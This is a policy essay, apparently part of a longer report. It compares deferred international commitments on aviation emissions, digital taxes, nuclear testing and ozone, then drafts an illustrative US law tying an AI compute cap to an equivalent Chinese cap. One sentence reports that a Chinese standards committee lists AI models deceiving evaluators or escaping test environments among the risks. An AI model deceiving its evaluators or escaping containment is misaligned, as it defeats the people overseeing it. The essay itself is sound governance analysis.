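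The talks resumed, but Trump ended them again in October over an advertisement by the province of Ontario. They had lasted less than four months after Canada gave up the tax, and had produced no agreement. In November the Canadian government introduced legislation to repeal the tax. At the start of 2026 Britain, France, Italy and Spain were still collecting their digital taxes, India had abolished its own, and the general promise to hold back on such taxes had lapsed two years earlier.

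### How the two suspensions compare

| Point | Aviation | Digital taxes |
|---|---|---|
| What governments deferred | A law already in force | Taxes that most had not yet passed |
| If nobody acts by the deadline | The law applies again | Governments may tax, but no tax begins |
| What happened to the deadlines | Three extensions, with the latest ending on 31 December 2026 | One conditional extension, which failed |
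| Restraint during the wait | Flights within Europe stayed in the market | Older taxes continued |
| Could the United States block the international scheme? | Not by itself | Yes |
| International result by 2026 | A weak scheme in operation | A convention not open for signature |

The EU's suspended aviation charge was set to return automatically, so ICAO's members knew they would face it again if they did nothing, and the EU did not need another vote to carry out the threat. When the promise not to introduce digital taxes lapsed, no tax took effect automatically. A government that wanted one still had to get it through its own parliament and then face the United States alone, and few tried.

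The threat to revive a suspended measure works only if other governments believe it. The EU has granted a new exemption at each deadline, so foreign governments have had less reason to fear the next one. The Commission's proposal would weaken the threat further for the United States and China, since it would exempt their routes even after CORSIA had failed both tests. Inside the EU, the deadline still forces governments to discuss the matter again and prevents opponents from winning by default.

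Retaliation made both the EU and Canada back down, even though the EU is a far larger market. The European law had also survived a court challenge, and most airlines were cooperating with it. The EU's size did help it get better terms. It kept its charge on flights within Europe and got negotiations at ICAO, whereas Canada, which sends most of its exports to the United States, gave up its whole tax within two days.

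### Agreement or delay?

The EU's first suspension probably helped to produce an agreement. Governments had assigned aviation emissions to ICAO in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but the agency produced no binding scheme for fifteen years. It promised one within a year of the EU's suspension and adopted it three years after that. The threat of the European law was a large part of the reason, but countries that considered the law illegal would have found it hard to negotiate while their airlines were paying. Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes To Extend EU ETS To International Flights Beyond Europe* also treats the development of CORSIA and the scope of the European market as closely linked.

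The later extensions are harder to defend. Once ICAO had adopted CORSIA, the EU had less to gain from waiting, and the scheme required no offsets in its first three years. More than half of Europe's aviation emissions went unpriced, according to T&E. The 2017 extension could have included the tests that lawmakers added in 2023, which would have forced the parties to confront the dispute while ICAO was still writing the detailed rules.

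Without the suspension, the EU would have had to fine American and Chinese airlines whose governments had told them not to pay, and perhaps ban them from European airports. It might have given up the law within months. Or it might have limited the charge to departing flights, as the 2023 directive envisages, and kept most airlines in the market. The high rate of emissions reporting in 2012 makes the second outcome plausible, but reporting emissions costs airlines much less than paying for them.

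The promise to hold off on new digital taxes gave governments more time to negotiate, but they reached no agreement on those taxes. It did help avert a trade war, because Washington withdrew tariffs it had been ready to impose. The OECD countries' other project, a 15% minimum tax on large companies' profits, went ahead in many countries through national laws, which did not need the convention. Without the promise, more governments would probably have passed digital taxes between 2021 and 2023, when a less hostile American administration was looking for a settlement. Some would have faced tariffs. But France and Britain, which had taxed first, were still collecting revenue at the start of 2026, while Canada, which had waited for the convention, had neither a digital tax nor a treaty.

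## What the cases share, where they differ, and what carries over to AI

The table compares nine cases since 1946 in which governments held back a commitment, or a treaty stayed out of force, until somebody else acted. Climate policy accounts for three of them. The "NPT latecomers" are West Germany, Italy, the Benelux countries and Japan.

| Episode | Who waited for whom | Trigger | Interim rule | Deadline | Body already there? | Years | Outcome |
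|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | The US and the Soviet Union for each other | Control in "effective operation", undefined | None | None | No | 3 | No deal, and a Soviet bomb |
| NPT latecomers | Six states for the IAEA | Agreed terms of inspection | Older inspections continued | None until they ratified | Yes | About 6 | All six ratified |
| Test ban | Members for the holdouts | 44 listed states ratify | National moratoria | None | Provisional only | 30 so far | Not in force, but few tests |
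| Ozone | Producing countries for each other | 11 states with two thirds of consumption | Aerosol bans in some countries | Target date of 1 January 1989 | Framework treaty only | 1.3 | In force on time |
| US Senate on climate | The US for developing countries | Limits on them in the same period | None | None | Framework treaty only | About 4 | US rejected Kyoto |
| Kyoto's start | Ratifying states for Russia | 55 parties and 55% of industrial countries' emissions | None in the treaty | None | Framework treaty only | 7 | In force without the US |
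| EU's 30% offer | The EU for other large emitters | "Comparable" cuts, undefined | A 20% cut | None | Framework treaty only | Nearly 3 | EU kept to 20% |
| Aviation | The EU for ICAO | A global scheme, with a numerical test from 2023 | Charges within Europe | Yes, extended three times | Yes | 14 | Weak global scheme |
| Digital taxes | Governments for an OECD treaty | Treaty in force | Existing taxes continued | End of 2023 | Yes, as a forum | 2 | Promise lapsed, no treaty |

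An existing organisation did not guarantee a short wait. The IAEA, ICAO and the OECD were all already operating, but only the NPT latecomers got most of what they had asked for. The ozone treaty took effect fastest, and it had no inspectorate.

### Five patterns and their exceptions

The next table shows how well five generalisations fit the nine cases. A case fits a generalisation if it has both the supposed cause and result, or neither. For instance, the Baruch Plan fits the claim about specific conditions because its condition was vague and nobody met it.

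| Pattern | Fits | Exceptions and mixed cases | No real test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits end when the condition is specific and within the waiting state's reach | Baruch, NPT, test ban, ozone, Senate, EU offer, digital taxes | Kyoto's start, aviation | None |
| Triggers that depend on many particular states fail | Test ban, Senate, EU offer | None | The other six |
| An interim rule cuts the cost of delay | Baruch, NPT, test ban, ozone, Senate, EU offer, aviation | Digital taxes | Kyoto's start |
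| A measure in law gives more leverage than a promise | Aviation | NPT, ozone, digital taxes | The other five |
| Provisional bodies do useful work before a treaty binds | NPT, test ban | Baruch, digital taxes | The other five |

The claim about specific, reachable conditions fits the cases well partly because a condition is easy to call reachable once somebody has met it. A fairer test is who could block the condition when a government set it, and whether they wanted to. The Soviet Union wanted inspectors in West Germany, so it had reason to help. China and India had no reason to accept emission limits to satisfy the US Senate. Kyoto's entry into force is an exception because the ratifying states could not meet the condition themselves, but Russia was willing to bargain over its ratification. In the aviation case, ICAO adopted a global scheme in 2016, but the EU still extended its suspension.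 The numerical test of 2023 later produced a clear result, and the Commission still proposed two more years of exemption.

Only the test ban listed many states by name, so the evidence against long lists is weak. An unwilling state can block an agreement with a short list just as well. The Baruch Plan needed the consent of one rival, and the digital tax treaty could not take effect without the United States.

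Interim rules reduced the harm from delay but also made delay easier to tolerate. Moratoria stopped most nuclear tests, so India and Pakistan lost little by staying out of the treaty. An interim rule also has to restrain the right thing. The digital tax promise froze only new taxes, so the countries that had kept out of the dispute bore the cost of waiting while France and Britain went on collecting theirs.

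The claim that a national law gives a state leverage abroad has more exceptions than successes. The EU's aviation law prompted ICAO to act, but the American aerosol ban did not persuade Europe in seven years, and Canada repealed its tax under threat. West Germany got favourable terms without any new law, by withholding its ratification. A law seems to give leverage when it burdens the other side and the state behind it can withstand retaliation. A domestic cap on compute would not meet the first condition, because it would place no burden on foreign developers. Limits on chip exports would give a government more to bargain with.

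Provisional bodies can remove technical excuses, but not necessarily political refusals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that effective verification could help bring about agreements. The test-ban network is a reason not to rely on this. It can detect explosions well below its design target, yet nine of the listed states still have not ratified the treaty.

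### What nine cases can prove

Even a pattern without exceptions would be weak evidence. A rule that holds 72% of the time has about a 5% chance of holding in all of nine independent cases (0.72^9 ≈ 0.05). These cases are also not independent, since three concern nuclear weapons, four concern greenhouse gases, and the United States had a large part in nearly all of them.

The choice of cases also matters, because all nine here involve waiting. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys a different set that includes the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, in which rivals accepted limits together. A comparison based on those cases would make a joint start look much more normal.

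A deeper problem is that governments choose which treaties to attempt. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, compare governments to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals. The orchestra may make no more mistakes than before, but only because it has switched to easier music. States likewise mostly comply with treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

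The article illustrates this with two countries that each start with a 100% tariff. The temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the agreed cut gets deeper. To hold both countries to a 5% cut, each must be ready to punish cheating for two periods. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

In the nine cases, states mostly accepted limits that required little sacrifice. Substitutes for CFCs were affordable, the main nuclear powers had already tested as much as they needed to, and Kyoto required no cuts from Russia. The Baruch Plan required the greatest sacrifice and produced nothing. A strict compute cap would require leading states to give up something they value highly, so the successes among the nine probably overstate its chances.

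### Where AI differs

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and argues that the differences can be as instructive as the similarities. Six differences affect whether a state should wait for an international body before limiting AI compute.

AI improves within months. The ozone treaty took under 16 months from signature to entry into force, the shortest wait of the nine. Training compute that doubles every six months would grow about sixfold in that time. Finke contrasts AI with ozone loss, which was slow and roughly linear, so governments could agree on research in 1985 and on limits later. AI's speed therefore weakens the case for a long wait before a joint limit, but it doesn't help a state that wants to limit compute alone first, because a rival could overtake it just as quickly.

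Two countries also hold most of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. This weakens the case for waiting for a worldwide body, since a country that made its limits conditional on its rivals' limits would have to name only one rival. But either country could then block the limits by refusing to adopt its own, and in one model that Hatz describes, technology races are particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched.

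Private companies do most AI development. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), their share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. Truman could have ordered American bombs dismantled, but a government that promises to limit AI must first have legal power over its companies. Similarly, the analyst Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents before they had anything to pass on through the planned channel. Private ownership therefore weakens the case for delaying reporting duties. It matters less to the timing of a cap, though companies will lobby against one whenever it is proposed.

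Because chips can be counted, an inspectorate that counts them is a realistic goal, which gives some support to waiting. The count would be rough at first. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate is about a third of China's total compute. Hidden chips would also be harder to detect than uranium because they emit no radiation.

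The way software spreads, however, is a reason not to wait. Governments can dismantle a bomb built during negotiations, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so waiting causes some harm that a later treaty could not undo.

Finally, governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas after Hiroshima nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do. In November 2026 Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", according to VOA. A Chinese standards committee has listed models that deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments among the risks. But The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* explains that the committee's framework is only guidance. This disagreement strengthens the case for waiting before imposing a strict cap, since a rival that does not share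 the fear is unlikely to match the cap. It is also a reason to start collecting reports, which could help settle who is right.

### A clause for a national law

A government could combine several of these ideas in one statute. Suppose that the US Congress passed the following law in early 2027, with illustrative figures and dates:

1. From 1 July 2027, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or runs an AI data centre above 10 megawatts, must report it to the national authority and admit its inspectors.
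2. Nobody, including the government, may train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP once a certifying panel finds that China has adopted an equivalent cap and that American inspectors have visited its declared data centres. Chinese inspectors will have the same access in the United States. China's cap counts if it is in force or will take effect on the same day as this one.
3. If the cap has not taken effect by 1 July 2029, both houses of Congress must vote within 60 days on whether to impose it anyway, repeal it or set a new date.
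4. The president may suspend the cap 30 days after China repeals its own or stops admitting inspectors. The reporting duties continue.

The same-day wording prevents a deadlock. If China passed an identical law without it, each country would wait for the other's cap to take effect, and neither cap would start.

The panel must also confirm that inspectors have made their visits, because a right to inspect may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand challenge inspections, but nobody has ever carried one out, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

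The suspension rule's 30-day period depends on how fast China could exploit a withdrawal. A cluster equal to 100,000 H100s, running at half speed, performs about 10^20 operations a second and would need 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. If a training run of that size started on the day the inspectors left, American companies could resume training almost three months before it finished. A cluster ten times as large would finish in under 12 days, so the rule would have to change as data centres grew.

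The draft treaties allow more time. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

### Three futures

Suppose China passes a similar law in March 2028, inspectors from both countries make their visits over the summer, and the panel certifies the Chinese cap in October. Both caps then begin on the same day. The American authority has been collecting reports for 15 months, so it can give the Chinese inspectors a list of sites immediately. Neither country has limited itself alone, and they needed no new organisation.

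If China stalls, the vote matters more. Chinese officials might praise the idea of a cap but argue until July 2029 about access to military sites. By then, at the present rate, training compute would have grown sixteenfold since the reporting duties began. Congress would have two years of reports on American training runs. It would still have to choose between imposing a cap alone, which could end the United States' lead, and granting an extension, which might be the first of several, as it was for the EU's aviation law.

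China would know the date too. If it expected Congress to impose the cap regardless, it would do better to keep stalling and get American restraint without accepting a cap itself. It would have reason to hurry only if it wanted a joint cap and believed Congress might withdraw the offer. An automatic start would therefore be a mistake here. An automatic return served the EU well, but foreign airlines would have had to pay the EU's charge, whereas Chinese developers would benefit from a cap that applied only to Americans.

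In the third future, governments never create an international body to verify AI compute. The law could still work, because the United States and China could inspect each other directly. If they refused, the cap would not start and Congress would vote in 2029 as before. The reporting duties would still have produced a register of large data centres and a trained inspectorate, much as the test-ban organisation built its monitoring network without a treaty in force.

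A smaller country that copied the clause would have more trouble. It would give the United States and China a veto over its cap. It might also have no inspectors of its own in their data centres, and would then have to trust what the two governments told it.

### Weak points

The hardest question is who certifies that the Chinese cap is equivalent. A president who opposed the cap could decline to certify, and one who wanted a diplomatic success might certify too easily. An independent panel would be less partisan, but it would depend on the intelligence services for much of its evidence and could not publish all of it. Congress could reduce these risks by requiring the panel to give its reasons and reserving the power to overrule it.

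Equivalence is also hard to judge. China's binding rules on generative AI apply when a company offers a service to the public, according to The Indian Express. A Chinese cap written the same way could set the same FLOP limit as another country's but leave out a model that a company or the army trained for its own use. The panel would have to compare whom each law covers as well as its FLOP limit.

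That number would also go out of date as training methods improved. If the American authority lowered its cap to compensate, the Chinese cap would no longer be equivalent until China lowered it too.

Like the strict draft treaties, the clause puts no limit on training before the trigger, so companies could rush to finish their largest runs. A temporary freeze starting the day both laws passed would help prevent this, but each government would have to trust the other before the inspectors had finished their visits.

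The clause also does not specify when a cap that is working should end. None of the eight treaty regimes Finke surveyed sets criteria for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Finke's proposal would run for five years. If members had not agreed by then on conditions for relaxing the limits, they could extend it by two years or let it end.

A later government might not honour any of this. Congress can repeal its own laws or ignore the date for the vote, and a court would be unlikely to force it to hold one. China would also remember that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice used the exit clause of the Paris climate agreement. Reciprocity gives some protection, since an American repeal would free China from its own cap. Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic safeguard, in which each country could permanently shut down the other's chip clusters.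 This would make promises much harder to break, but it would also give each country's main rival the power to disable its AI industry.
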